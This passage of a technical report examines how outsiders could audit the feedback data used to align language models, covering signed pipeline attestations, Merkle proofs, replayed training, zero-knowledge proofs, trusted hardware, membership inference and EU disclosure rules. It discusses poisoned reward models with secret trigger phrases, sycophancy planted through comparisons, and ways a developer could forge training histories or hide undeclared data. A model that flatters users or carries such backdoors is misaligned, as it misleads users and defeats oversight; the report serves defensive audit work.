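| 1. Collect | Prompts, answers by version 3.1 of the model, both versions of the instructions | 120,000 vendor comparisons, 50,000 AI judgements and 36,000 votes | Annotators' numbers, the judging model and its principles, dates | The vendor for its own file, and the developer's systems for the other two |
| 2. Filter | The three files, with 206,000 records | 200,000 records, and a list of the 6,000 removed | The filter's code and settings | The developer's data platform |
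| 3. Merge labels | The 200,000 records | One training file and its Merkle root | The rule for converting labels, and the weight of four for each vote | The data platform and a second team |
| 4. Train the reward model | The training file and the starting weights | The reward model | Training code, settings and software versions | The training cluster |
| 5. Train the model | The reward model, the language model's starting weights and the prompts | The released model | Training code, settings and the penalty for drifting | The training cluster and the person who approves the release |

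If several annotators had judged each pair, the attestation for step 3 would also name the majority rule.

An auditor would start with the released model and work backwards. The model's hash must match the product of step 5, the reward model used there must match the product of step 4, and so on back to the vendor's delivery. If someone replaced the training file after the merge, the hash in step 4 would not match the one in step 3. The auditor can also check whether the filter dropped any comparisons without recording them, because the 200,000 kept and the 6,000 removed must add up to the 206,000 collected.

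The developer does not need to know how the vendor organises its work. In-toto lets whoever is responsible for a step write a smaller layout for it, so the vendor could attest judging, review and export separately. If an export script swapped the columns, the error would then show up between two of the vendor's own steps.

*Attestream* (2026) proposes a stronger record of the handover, in which the supplier and the customer (here, the developer) both sign each delivery. Each record refers to the previous delivery, and the customer later registers any model it trains on the data. The developer could not then deny having received the 60,000 comparisons made under the first instructions. But the developer registers its own models, so it could leave out one it wanted to hide.

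The 50,000 AI judgements need a different kind of evidence because no vendor is involved. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a design for a comparable task, scoring grant applications. The design uses a trusted execution environment, hardware that isolates a computation and signs a report of what code ran. The signed result ties each score to an approved model, rubric and prompt, and to the exact application. A developer could produce the same kind of signed result for each pair of answers its judging model compares.

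The chain depends on trusting whoever writes the layout, a serious weakness that software teams seldom have to worry about. Carl trusts Alice and uses in-toto to check other people. But an outsider auditing a feedback pipeline wants to check the developer, who has Alice's role, writes the layout and controls most of the keys. If the developer leaves out a step in which it selected 25,000 sycophantic comparisons, every remaining check could still pass.

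Outside parties can reduce this problem. The developer could register its layout with an independent SCITT service before training, so it can't later remove an embarrassing step. An auditor could rerun the filter and sign the result alongside the data platform. The vendor, which already signs, is a separate company, but it depends on the developer for business.

None of this proves that the training cluster used the file named in step 4. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) notes that provenance can establish which datasets were eligible for training, but showing which batches the developer used takes a separate proof.

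### Proving that one comparison was in the set

The Merkle root in step 3 commits the developer to all 200,000 comparisons. Each round of hashing in pairs roughly halves the number of hashes:

200,000 → 100,000 → 50,000 → 25,000 → 12,500 → 6,250 → 3,125 → 1,563 → 782 → 391 → 196 → 98 → 49 → 25 → 13 → 7 → 4 → 2 → 1

This takes 18 rounds. The same number follows from powers of two, since 200,000 is more than 2¹⁷ (131,072) but less than 2¹⁸ (262,144).

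To prove that comparison 84,112 belongs to the set, the developer gives the auditor the comparison, its salt and one neighbouring hash for each round. A SHA-256 hash takes up 32 bytes, so the size of the proof is:

18 × 32 = 576 bytes

The auditor then checks it as follows:

1. Hash the comparison together with its salt.
2. Combine the result with the first neighbouring hash and hash the pair.
3. Repeat this with the other 17 neighbouring hashes in order.
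4. Compare the final result with the signed root.

If someone has changed the label from A to B, the first hash will be different, and so will every hash after it. The proof stays short even for very large datasets because its length grows with the logarithm of the number of records, as *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (2026) notes for a log of signed files. A set of 400,000 comparisons would add just one hash to the proof.

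The proof covers only what the developer included in the record before hashing it. If the weight of each comparison is stored in a separate settings file, a user vote weighted four produces the same proof as a user vote weighted one. The attestation for step 3 should therefore include a hash of that file.

Proving that a comparison is absent takes more work. Suppose the developer promises to remove comparison 84,112 before training the next model. If it sorts the new set by comparison number, it can prove that 84,111 and 84,113 are next to each other in the tree. The auditor also needs some assurance that the whole set is sorted, since the developer could otherwise have put 84,112 somewhere else.

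### Systems for machine learning

Atlas, a system by Spoczynski and colleagues, comes closest to implementing the whole chain. Software running alongside the training pipeline hashes every dataset and model that enters or leaves it. The software records each step in a signed manifest that includes the hash of the previous step's attestation. The manifests use C2PA, the format used for content credentials, and a modified version of Sigstore's Rekor log stores the results. Before the pipeline accepts a file, a verification service checks who signed it, whether it matches the expected hash, and whether the earlier steps ran as planned.

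Spoczynski and colleagues tried Atlas on two small fine-tuning projects, one using BERT, an early language model, and the other using a reranker, a model that sorts search results by relevance. Atlas increased training time by less than 8%, mostly because of creating manifests. That figure may not apply to frontier training runs, which spread the work over thousands of chips, because Spoczynski and colleagues list support for distributed training as future work.

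The reranker's training data are structured much like preference data. Each record contains a query, a text that matches it and a text that does not, just as a comparison contains a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one. Atlas could therefore probably process a file of comparisons without much change. It would include the annotator's number and the version of the instructions only if the labelling platform had already recorded them.

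Atlas treats data suppliers, cloud companies and hosting sites as possible attackers. It assumes that the transparency service, the verifiers and the model's users are trustworthy, that the hardware and cryptography work correctly, and that everyone manages their keys well. Physical attacks on the hardware are outside its scope. Atlas defends against producers leaving something out by recording dependencies and operations, but this helps only if the omitted step ran on a machine that Atlas was monitoring. The security analysis is an argument about how the design should perform and includes no trial attacks.

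*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a promotion gate, a checkpoint that a model or dataset must pass before a company may use it. The supplier provides signed in-toto attestations covering the data versions, sampling rules, code, settings and hardware used in training. A CycloneDX bill of materials covers the release. The gate checks the signatures, scans the files for malicious code, and allows, quarantines or blocks the artifact.

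Quarantine is a sensible option because so few suppliers sign anything. In Tan and colleagues' example, a team downloads a model with no signing identity, in a format that can run code when it loads. The gate holds the model, lists what is missing, and leaves the decision to a person. For feedback data, the gate could hold a vendor's delivery until the vendor explains why 500 comparisons come with no version of the instructions.

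The gate is only a design so far. Tan and colleagues plan to test it on a compromised software package, malicious files from Hugging Face, and models with backdoors. They also plan to measure delays and false alarms. They don't expect file scans to find subtle backdoors, so they suggest additional tests of the model for those.

Other tools cover a single step. The Open Source Security Foundation's Model Signing project lets a developer sign a model's files so a customer can check who released them and whether anyone has changed them since. Spoczynski and colleagues describe it as a useful building block, but it does not trace the data behind the model. In the invented chain, it would cover only the product of step 5.

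Speed matters if a company wants to check files every time it uses them. Gan and Ghodsi (2025) report in *Sentry* that GPT2-XL, a model with about 1.6 billion parameters, took 34 seconds to save and up to 26 more to hash with ordinary methods. Their system hashes files on the graphics chips that train the model, and was up to 269 times faster for models and 180 times faster for datasets. It also attaches a hash to each item, so it can handle data from several suppliers, which training programs usually shuffle together. This would suit a mixture of vendor comparisons, AI judgements and user votes. Sentry assumes that the supplier is honest when signing, so a poisoned dataset signed by its creator would pass.

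No one has published a trial of these systems on preference comparisons, and there is no public sign that a frontier developer uses one for its feedback data. Spoczynski and colleagues noted in 2025, however, that SLSA was beginning to be used in fine-tuning. A company could also be signing its processing steps privately, though that would not help outsiders.

### How far the comparison with software holds

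Programmers can often check a build by repeating it. With the same source code and tools, a second machine should produce exactly the same file, and a different hash is a sign of tampering. In *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) argue that this check doesn't work for trained models, because two runs of the same procedure on the same machines produce different weights.

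Rounding is part of the reason that repeating a training run may not produce an identical model. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Graphics chips add numbers in an order that can vary between runs, and the tiny differences build up over a long training run. If an attacker takes over the training cluster and produces a backdoored model, its attestations will look valid, and a second training run will not show whether the model was tampered with. Cesarano and Monperrus conclude that SLSA and in-toto shift the problem from trusting the file to trusting whoever signs for it.

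The main lesson from software supply chains is to separate the steps that can be repeated exactly from those that can't. In the invented chain, an auditor could rerun steps 2 and 3 and expect identical hashes. Those steps include filtering, label conversion and vote weighting, so rerunning them would expose many of the faults a developer can introduce after collection. Step 1 can't be repeated exactly, because annotators may choose differently the second time.

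For steps 4 and 5, an auditor could retrain the reward model several times and check whether the original behaves like the new versions. This would reveal a large change, such as thousands of swapped labels, but would probably miss a backdoor, since Rando and Tramèr's poisoned reward models performed normally without the secret phrase. The remaining options are hardware attestation and training proofs, but neither works yet at the scale of frontier training. Software has gaps here too. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* had to exclude packages without a public source repository from its rebuilding experiment.

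Another difference is that harmful software does something a computer can detect, such as contacting an unknown server, while harmful feedback data may consist of ordinary sentences. Blank and colleagues found almost nothing suspicious in the comparisons that made OLMo 3 more sycophantic. Even honest judgements can mislead, because some answers have no opinion behind them, and a signature protects these as well as it protects real preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues placed annotators' responses on a spectrum between the two, and found that dropping inconsistent annotators moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale.

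This objection is correct, but it applies to software too. Jia Tan's signature did not reveal the backdoor in xz. In both fields, attestations establish who did what, and people need other tests to decide whether the result is harmful. An in-toto attestation can also record that a program passed its tests. A developer could similarly attest that it had tested version 3.1 of its model for sycophancy before using the model's answers, and name the test and the score. An auditor would then know which traits nobody had checked.

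A model's ancestry is also more complicated than most programs'. The invented language model descends from its own starting weights, the reward model, the judging model and version 3.1, which wrote the answers. Each of those has its own training data. Cesarano and Monperrus argue that in-toto and SLSA can't describe this kind of ancestry because they represent steps with a single parent.

That seems too strong for in-toto, whose links can list any number of materials. Step 5 in the table above lists three. But the list does not show how much each material contributed, or why the developer released one version of the model rather than another. Getting other companies to take part is harder. If the judging model belongs to a competitor, the developer can record its name and version but probably can't obtain attestations for its training data.

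Cesarano and Monperrus suggest lineage attestations, in which a company signs a limited claim about an artifact's origins without revealing the details. For example, the competitor could attest that it did not train the judging model on data from a particular vendor. They expect companies to do this only under pressure from regulators or customers, since such claims may expose trade secrets or create legal liability.

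Perhaps the most practical difference is that feedback data have no public catalogue of known faults. The xz backdoor is listed in a public catalogue of software flaws as CVE-2024-3094, so a company with good bills of materials can quickly find every affected machine. If researchers discovered a fault in UltraFeedback, they would have no standard place to report it and no way to notify everyone who had trained on it.

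In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory identified 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion images with captions. The Observatory recommended withdrawing models trained on the dataset where feasible. According to Cesarano and Monperrus, nobody could withdraw the models automatically, because no software connected the dataset to the models derived from it.

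SCITT could support a catalogue of warnings about public datasets. Researchers would register signed warnings that identify a dataset by its hash, and developers would search the catalogue for the hashes listed in their own bills of materials. A warning about the whole file would miss filtered copies, since removing one comparison changes the hash. Warnings about individual comparisons would still match, but only if everyone hashed the text in the same way and without a salt. Salts protect annotators by preventing this kind of matching, so a developer would need to keep both a salted hash of each comparison's full record for the log and a private, unsalted hash of its prompt and answers for searching the catalogue.

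## Proving that the declared data trained the model

In the chain for the invented dataset, only the training cluster's attestation links the training file to the reward model. The developer controls that cluster and could sign a false statement.

An outsider may want proof that the developer used the 200,000 declared comparisons and that it used nothing else. The second claim is harder to prove because the outsider doesn't know what to look for. If the developer also trained on 2,100 undeclared comparisons that reward flattery, every record about the declared file would still be accurate.

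A claim that the developer used only the declared data also needs a starting point. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), a proposal for a public trust that would supply training data, raises the possibility that a developer trains on private data first and then on the trust's data. For alignment training, the natural starting point is the pretrained model, but a proof that begins there can't rule out that the model learned to flatter from its pretraining text.

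### Repeating parts of the training run

During training, developers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) proposed using them as evidence. The developer lists the data it used between each checkpoint and the next. An auditor picks a few of these intervals, trains the earlier checkpoint on the listed data and compares the result with the later checkpoint.

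Proof-of-learning was meant to settle disputes over who owns a model. Inventing a training history from the final weights alone was supposed to take a thief as much computation as training the model honestly. But researchers soon found ways to forge one with less. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) describes forgeries that work under many settings of the check, and concludes that nobody can build a provably secure version without a better understanding of how training works.

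Some forgers choose starting weights that are already close to the final model. Others design or reorder the data so that each step moves the weights where they want. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed a defence against both. The developer must calculate the random seed for training from the data:

seed = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₙ), r)

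Here H is a hash function, d₁ to dₙ are the training examples and r is a short random number that the developer picks. The seed determines the order of the data and, for a model trained from scratch, the starting weights. Changing one label produces a different seed and a completely different order, so the developer can't tailor an example to the weights the model will have when it trains on that example.

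An auditor then checks the run as follows:

1. The developer hands over the data, code, settings and checkpoints.
2. The auditor recalculates the seed and confirms the order of the data.
3. The auditor tests about 1% of the examples for recent memorisation. A model tends to fit an example unusually well just after training on it, so each segment's data should match the checkpoint that follows.
4. The auditor looks for unusually large changes between checkpoints.
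5. The auditor retrains any suspicious segments, and perhaps a few random ones.

Retraining won't reproduce the checkpoint exactly because of rounding differences, so the auditor has to set a tolerance. Choi and colleagues divide the distance between the retrained and reported checkpoints by the average distance the two moved from the previous checkpoint. If both moved 10 units and finished 0.5 apart, the error is 5%. The auditor compares this with the error between honest repetitions of the same training.

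The new tests use about 1.3% as much compute as the original training run, not counting any retraining. Choi and colleagues tried them mainly on a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, and also on public checkpoints of models with up to 1 billion parameters. The tests detected training histories that joined two separate runs or included invented checkpoints.

The tests were less effective against undeclared data. The memorisation test can't find it, because the auditor has no copy to test. Retraining detected additions equal to 5% of a segment, but the auditor has to retrain the segment that contains them. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that someone could add a modest amount of data to a few segments without being detected, and that their method can't yet spot inserted backdoors. Their experiments cover only pretraining, and a reward model may not memorise comparisons in the same way.

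### Repeating the run exactly

Cesarano and Monperrus argued that repeating a training run is a poor check because the weights come out differently each time. But in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) obtained identical results on three types of NVIDIA chip by calculating at higher precision and sharing some rounding decisions. They tested only small models, the largest with 117 million parameters.

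In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.61 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens (words or parts of words) in a way that lets anyone replay any of the roughly 81,000 pretraining steps and get exactly the same bits. Their software adds numbers in a fixed order, rounds them the same way on every chip and calculates each random number from its position in the run. An auditor can replay a step on an ordinary computer, even one with a different make of chip, and compare the hash of the result with the published hash.

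The drawback is that training on Donaghy and colleagues' six-machine cluster ran about five times slower than with well-optimised standard software, not counting the time needed to hash the model after every step. Replaying the whole run on one machine isn't feasible, so they want many volunteers to check a few steps each.

Feedback training is much shorter. If each of the 200,000 comparisons contains 1,000 tokens, one pass through them covers 200 million tokens, or one two-thousandth of OPEN-1B's total. Training OPEN-1B took about 28 days on 48 chips. At the same rate per token, an auditor could replay the training of a reward model of that size in about 16 hours on one chip. The auditor would first have to adapt the software to reward models, and a larger model would take longer, but the compute required would be reasonable for an audit.

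Checking only a sample would be cheaper but much weaker. Suppose the reward model trains in 3,125 steps of 64 comparisons, and the developer hides the 2,100 undeclared comparisons in 33 of those steps. An auditor who replays *m* steps at random misses all 33 with a probability of about:

(1 − m/3,125)³³

Replaying 31 steps (1% of the run) gives a 28% chance of catching the developer, and replaying 312 steps raises it to 97%. If the auditor replays every step and all the hashes match, the developer added nothing between the starting weights and the finished reward model.

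*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) moves much of this work into the training run. A program on the developer's machines signs a record of each step, with hashes of the data and a compressed fingerprint of the weights before and after. It also replays randomly chosen steps during training. A verifier can later ask whether the developer used a particular example or left it out. The system increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11% on a model with 2 billion parameters.

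The practical version depends on a program that Liu and Sharma have scrambled to make it hard to copy or alter. They assume that a developer with full control of the training process can't forge the program's behaviour, which is a strong assumption if the developer has a lot of money and a reason to cheat.

*Verde* (2025) has several companies run the same training job and a referee settle any disagreement. This works if at least one of the companies is honest. But a developer that won't publish its feedback data is unlikely to give it to several other companies.

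### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone demonstrate that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A developer could use one to show that it trained a model on a particular file while keeping the file and the training calculations private. The method described in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* has five stages:

1. **Commit.** The developer publishes the Merkle root of its dataset, a hash of the starting weights and a hash of the training settings.
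2. **Sample.** The software picks examples for each step. The verifier can recalculate the choice from a public seed, or the developer can keep the choice secret and prove that each example belongs to the dataset.
3. **Prove each step.** The developer proves that the change in the weights follows from those examples and the declared settings.
4. **Combine.** The software merges the proofs for all the steps into one.
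5. **Verify.** Anyone with the published hashes can check the final proof.

The proof can also enforce quotas. Suppose the invented developer gives each of its 30,000 user votes a weight of four by showing it to the model four times. With a quota of 120,000 votes per pass, the proof would show that the developer hadn't shown them more often than that. The design includes a version for training directly on preference comparisons.

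A zero-knowledge proof gives an outsider the strongest evidence for this claim available without access to the data. Every change between the starting and final weights must come from the committed dataset, so the developer cannot have trained on 2,100 extra comparisons. The proof allows small rounding errors, but Choi and colleagues note that very small changes to weights could be used to insert a backdoor, so the permitted error needs to be very small.

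To make the calculations manageable, the method trains only a LoRA adapter. Each step took 16.8 to 31.2 seconds to prove. The final proof was 4 to 6 megabytes and took under 200 milliseconds to check. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) says the model's size was not reported, which makes these times hard to interpret.

*VeriLoRA* (2025), which also proves every stage of a LoRA training step, is a better guide to the time and memory needed for larger models. Xia and colleagues report proving times of 122 to 249 seconds per step for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about 1,000 times longer than the step itself. Proving one step for a model with 7 billion parameters uses about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, and fits on an 80-gigabyte chip only because the software handles one layer at a time.

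Proving the 3,125 steps of the invented reward model on one chip would take nine days at 249 seconds per step. It could take much longer, since a step with 64 comparisons may involve more work than the steps in the test. Splitting the work among many chips would shorten the wait but not reduce the total computation. A developer might accept this for a short LoRA run, but proofs for full training of a large model still require far too much computation.

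*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests the finished model, which avoids the computation needed to prove each training step. The developer commits to the model's weights before the auditor chooses the test texts, so the developer can't train the model to pass. The developer then proves what the model scored on those texts. Proving the main operations for a text of 512 tokens took 131 seconds with a 13-billion-parameter model, and verification took less than half a second.

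An auditor could use this to test a private model for sycophancy. But the result wouldn't show which data produced the model, and the test would miss a backdoor if it didn't include the secret phrase that triggers it. The test would be useful alongside a record of the training data but can't replace one.

A third design, ZkAudit, combines the two kinds of proof. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of cryptography and AI, the developer first proves that its committed dataset produced its committed model. Auditors can later request further calculations. For example, if someone discovered a secret phrase years after training, an auditor might ask how many comparisons contained it, without having to see the other comparisons.

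### Trusted execution environments

Trusted execution environments are faster than zero-knowledge proofs, but people who rely on them have to trust the chip maker. The hardware signs a report of the code it loaded, and even the computer's owner shouldn't be able to read or change what runs inside.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how attestation works when a model runs on graphics chips. The main processor and the graphics chip each produce a signed report. A remote user checks both reports against the manufacturers' keys, and the graphics chip releases the session keys only if the reports are valid.

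The reports cover the software at launch, so they don't by themselves identify the training data. A developer could fill this gap as follows:

1. It gives the auditor the training program, which accepts only a file with the declared hash.
2. The hardware loads the program and signs a report that includes its hash.
3. The program checks the training file and starting weights, then trains the model.
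4. The program signs the hashes of the file, the starting weights and the finished model, using a key that exists only inside the protected environment.
5. The auditor checks the hardware report and compares the hashes.

This could show that the developer added nothing, provided that the program cannot obtain data any other way. The auditor has to read the code to check this, because a program that downloads 2,100 undeclared comparisons would receive an equally valid report. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* recommends using the hardware to control access to data and enforce settings, and using zero-knowledge proofs to check the calculations.

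Large models need many chips, and older hardware doesn't protect all the connections between them. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that NVIDIA's H100 leaves its memory and the direct links between chips unencrypted. The newer B100, a Blackwell chip, encrypts both. But *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) found that even on Blackwell hardware, a customer can't verify the software that manages traffic between chips or the routes it sets up.

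The slowdown depends on the task. *The Serialized Bridge* summarises earlier results for NVIDIA's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100. Tasks dominated by calculation ran at close to normal speed, while those that moved a lot of data slowed down. These results are for models answering prompts. Training also sends large amounts of data between chips, so it could slow down more.

In 2025, researchers used attacks such as TEE.fail to show that someone with physical access to a server can extract the keys that sign attestation reports. This is a particular problem when the developer owns the servers, because the developer is the party the auditor is checking. An independent cloud provider would be a safer host.

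### Testing the model for traces of particular data

The methods described so far need the developer's cooperation, usually from before training begins. Membership inference can work after training. To use it, an auditor tests whether the model behaves as though it had trained on a particular record.

For preference comparisons, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards*, describe a method called PREMIA. It compares the model with a reference version from before preference training:

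score = P(chosen) / P₀(chosen) − P(rejected) / P₀(rejected)

P is the probability that the trained model assigns to an answer, and P₀ is the probability that the reference version assigns to the same answer. If training made the chosen answer 1.5 times as likely and the rejected one 0.8 times as likely, the score is 1.5 − 0.8 = 0.7. A high score suggests that the model trained on the comparison, but it could also have learned the same preference from similar examples.

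Liu and colleagues developed a test for reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answers. The auditor has the prompts but not the answers used in training. The auditor samples several answers from the model before and after training, then measures the change in accuracy and word probabilities.

The test covered models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. A prompt used in training scored higher than an unused one 71% to 84% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. At a threshold that wrongly flagged only 0.1% of unused prompts, the test caught 7% to 15% of the used ones.

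If an auditor tests 10,000 prompts and the developer used 1,000 of them, the test would, at those rates, correctly flag 70 to 150 prompts and wrongly flag about nine. A flag is therefore fairly good evidence that the developer used a prompt, but the lack of one is almost no evidence that the developer didn't, since the test misses at least 85% of the prompts used.

The test performed close to chance on prompts the model could already answer reliably before training. It improved as training continued, and a full run went through the prompts 60 times. Developers usually train reward models on each comparison only once, which may make the data harder to detect.

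Dataset inference combines many weak signals to test whether a model trained on a whole collection. Suppose a test scores a comparison used in training higher than an unused one only 55% of the time. If the scores follow a bell curve, used comparisons score about 0.18 standard deviations higher on average. With 1,000 suspect comparisons and 1,000 that the developer never had, the standard error of that difference is √(1/1,000 + 1/1,000), or about 0.045 standard deviations. The difference is then about four standard errors, which would happen by chance less than once in 25,000 tests.

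The unused comparisons must resemble the others in every relevant way. If they came from different annotators or a later month, the test might detect that difference rather than the effect of training. The invented vendor could withhold 1,000 randomly chosen comparisons from delivery, at a cost of $1,000, and use them as a fair control group if it later suspected another company of copying its data.

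Neither kind of test can show that a developer used no undeclared data. An auditor needs a copy of the suspect records to test for them, and even then a negative result is only weak evidence that they weren't used. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* gives this as a reason for developers to commit to their data before training, when such proof is still possible.

### When the model writes its own training data

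The answers that the reward model scores in the last stage of the invented pipeline don't exist when training starts, so the developer can't commit to them in advance. For this reason, Choi and colleagues exclude reinforcement learning from their method.

The developer can still commit to the prompts and the graders beforehand, then record the rest at each step:

| Part of the step | What the record must identify | How an auditor could check it |
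|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The full list and the seed that selects from it | Repeat the selection |
| Answers | The model checkpoint, sampling settings and random seed | Run the same checkpoint on the same prompts |
| Scores | The exact reward model, or the judging model and its rubric, or the checking code | Score the answers again |
| Weight update | The answers and scores used, and the weights before and after | Replay the update |

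*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes using some of these checks while training a 32-billion-parameter model. Volunteers around the world generated answers on their own computers, and a central team used the answers to update the model. The team needed to detect cheating because a volunteer might use a model that needed less compute, choose only easy prompts or cut answers short.

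Each volunteer's computer used *TOPLOC* (2025) to store a fingerprint of the model's internal calculations for every answer. A trusted checker ran the declared model over the finished answer and compared the fingerprints. The team also recalculated which prompts each volunteer should have received and rejected scores outside the allowed range. Creating the fingerprints slowed answer generation by about 1%.

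A matching fingerprint shows that the declared model processed the text, but not that it generated it. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) explains that someone could write any answer, run the model over it and submit a perfect fingerprint. To detect this, Jaghouar and colleagues also looked for unusual patterns in the word probabilities.

Karvonen and colleagues propose a stricter test. A language model picks each token partly at random, but an auditor who knows the random seed can predict almost every choice. The auditor runs the declared model over the answer and predicts each token from the ones before it. If the answer is genuine, more than 98% of the predictions match. One mismatch doesn't affect later predictions because the auditor always continues from the recorded text. The test can also help customers check that a company's online service runs the model covered by the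 company's training proof.

Checking an answer is quicker than generating it because the computer can process all the answer's tokens at once. Jaghouar and colleagues put the speedup at up to 100 times, while Karvonen and colleagues give a more cautious 3 to 5 times for this kind of processing. The size of the speedup affects how many answers an auditor can check.

A random sample is enough to find widespread cheating but not a small number of planted answers. Suppose the invented run includes 240,000 generated answers and the auditor checks 1,000. If another model wrote 1% of them, the sample would almost certainly include at least one. One of Sanderson and colleagues' attacks used only 22 poisoned refusals. If the developer planted that many answers, the sample would have about a 9% chance of including any of them, so an auditor worried about backdoors has to check every answer.

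Keeping copies of the model can also take a lot of storage, because the model changes after every update and the auditor needs the version that wrote each answer. A copy of a model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so 1,000 copies take up 14 terabytes. With exact replay, the developer could save fewer copies and let the auditor recreate the others. The fingerprints are much smaller. A system described in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) stores four bytes per token, or under half a gigabyte for 240,000 answers of 500 tokens.

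INTELLECT-2's checks protect a trusted trainer from untrusted volunteers. In an audit, the trainer is under suspicion, and it could pass every check on its recorded answers while secretly training on different ones, so the auditor would also have to replay the weight updates. The reward model also needs proof of training, because a hidden preference for flattery there would affect every score. If people grade the answers, nobody can rerun their judgement, so the auditor has to rely on records signed at the time.

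The table compares the methods. "Nothing added" always means nothing since the declared starting weights.

| Method | What it can establish | Can it show that nothing was added? | Cost | Largest demonstration | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate retraining (Choi and colleagues) | The checkpoints broadly fit the declared data | No. It can miss small additions | 1.3% of training, plus any retraining | 1 billion parameters | Research method, unsuitable for reinforcement learning |
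| Exact replay (OPEN-1B) | Each replayed step used exactly the declared data | Yes, if auditors replay every step | Training about 5 times slower, plus the replay | 1.6 billion | Working tools for one model's pretraining |
| Signed steps with random replay (Training Witnesses) | Which data the developer used at each step | With high probability, if the signing program is secure | Up to 19% more time | 2 billion | Early public system |
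| Zero-knowledge proof of training | The weights follow from a private, committed dataset | Yes, within a small rounding tolerance | About 1,000 times the training step | 13 billion, LoRA only | Research prototypes |
| Zero-knowledge test of the finished model | The model's score on the auditor's texts | No | 131 seconds for the main operations on one short text | 13 billion | Researchers have timed the main components |
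| Trusted execution environment | Which program ran and, with suitable code, which file it used | Yes, if the code accepts no other data and the hardware is secure | Small for heavy calculation, higher for moving data | Measurements cover answering prompts, not training | Chips on sale, but auditable training code also needed |
| Membership and dataset inference | Whether the model probably trained on known records | No | Several answers per prompt, or a set of unused records | 7 billion | Usable now as supporting evidence |
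| Checks on generated answers | Whether the declared model produced the recorded answers | No, unless the auditor also replays the updates | About 1% slower generation, plus checking | 32 billion | Used in an open training run |

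## What EU law makes developers disclose about feedback data

Most methods of checking which data trained a model need the developer's cooperation, and few developers have a reason to offer it. The EU's AI Act makes some of this cooperation compulsory. Developers of general-purpose AI models, such as the models behind chatbots, must publish a summary of their training data and keep fuller documentation for regulators. Both duties cover alignment data, although developers have to give very little detail about it in the public summary.

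### Where feedback data belong in the public summary

Article 53(1)(d) of the Act requires developers to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used for training. They must use a template from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for older ones. It also covers free and open-source models.

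Point 13 of the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) extends the public summary to every stage of training, "including model alignment and fine-tuning", and to every type of data, whether or not anyone holds rights in it.

The template divides feedback data among three sections. Data from users' interactions with the developer's products, which would include votes on answers, belong in section 2.4. AI feedback belongs in section 2.5, on synthetic data. Section 2.6 covers anything left over. Its examples include datasets labelled by people the developer commissioned and human-generated data used in reinforcement learning. This section has only one yes-or-no question and a box for a narrative description.

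The section in which a developer reports comparisons depends on how it obtained them. Comparisons that a vendor makes to order belong in section 2.6. Comparisons that a vendor sells ready-made probably belong in section 2.2.2, on private datasets from third parties, where the developer has to name a dataset only if its use is publicly known or the developer wants it to be. Free public datasets belong in section 2.1, where the developer has to name a dataset only if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of that type used in training.

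A public feedback dataset will almost never reach the 3% threshold. If a developer trains on 10 trillion tokens of public text, 3% is 300 billion tokens. UltraFeedback's 340,025 comparisons, at 1,000 tokens each, come to about 340 million tokens. The dataset would have to be almost 900 times larger for the developer to have to name it, even though developers have trained many models on it.

The Commission designed the template mainly to help people exercise their legal rights. A newspaper can find out whether a developer scraped its website, and a user can find out whether the developer trained on user conversations. The Commission also mentions researchers who want to study a model's risks, but a completed template may be of little use to someone investigating why a model flatters its users.

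### The summary for the invented dataset

Suppose the developer of the invented model pretrained it on 15 trillion tokens of text and then used the 200,000 comparisons. Its summary could contain these entries:

| Section | Possible entry | What an auditor would still not know |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 Overall size | Text, more than 10 trillion tokens | How much of the text was feedback data |
| 2.4 User data | Yes, text from our chat product | That the data included 30,000 votes, each with a weight of four |
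| 2.5 Synthetic data | Yes, text. The name of the judging model, if it is on the market, and a general description of any unreleased model | The 50,000 AI judgements, the principles behind them and which model wrote which answers |
| 2.6 Other sources | Yes. "Contractors compared pairs of answers for helpfulness and safety." | The vendor, the 400 annotators, their countries and pay, and the change of instructions |
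| 3 Data processing | Measures to respect copyright opt-outs and remove illegal content | The 6,000 votes that the filter removed, and the rule for converting labels |

The comparisons make up about 0.001% of the text, so the developer could leave them out of the total and still tick the same box for size. The sentence in section 2.6 would also be true if the vendor had employed 40 annotators instead of 400, or if an export script had swapped every label. None of the ten failures an auditor might look for in feedback data would show up in this summary.

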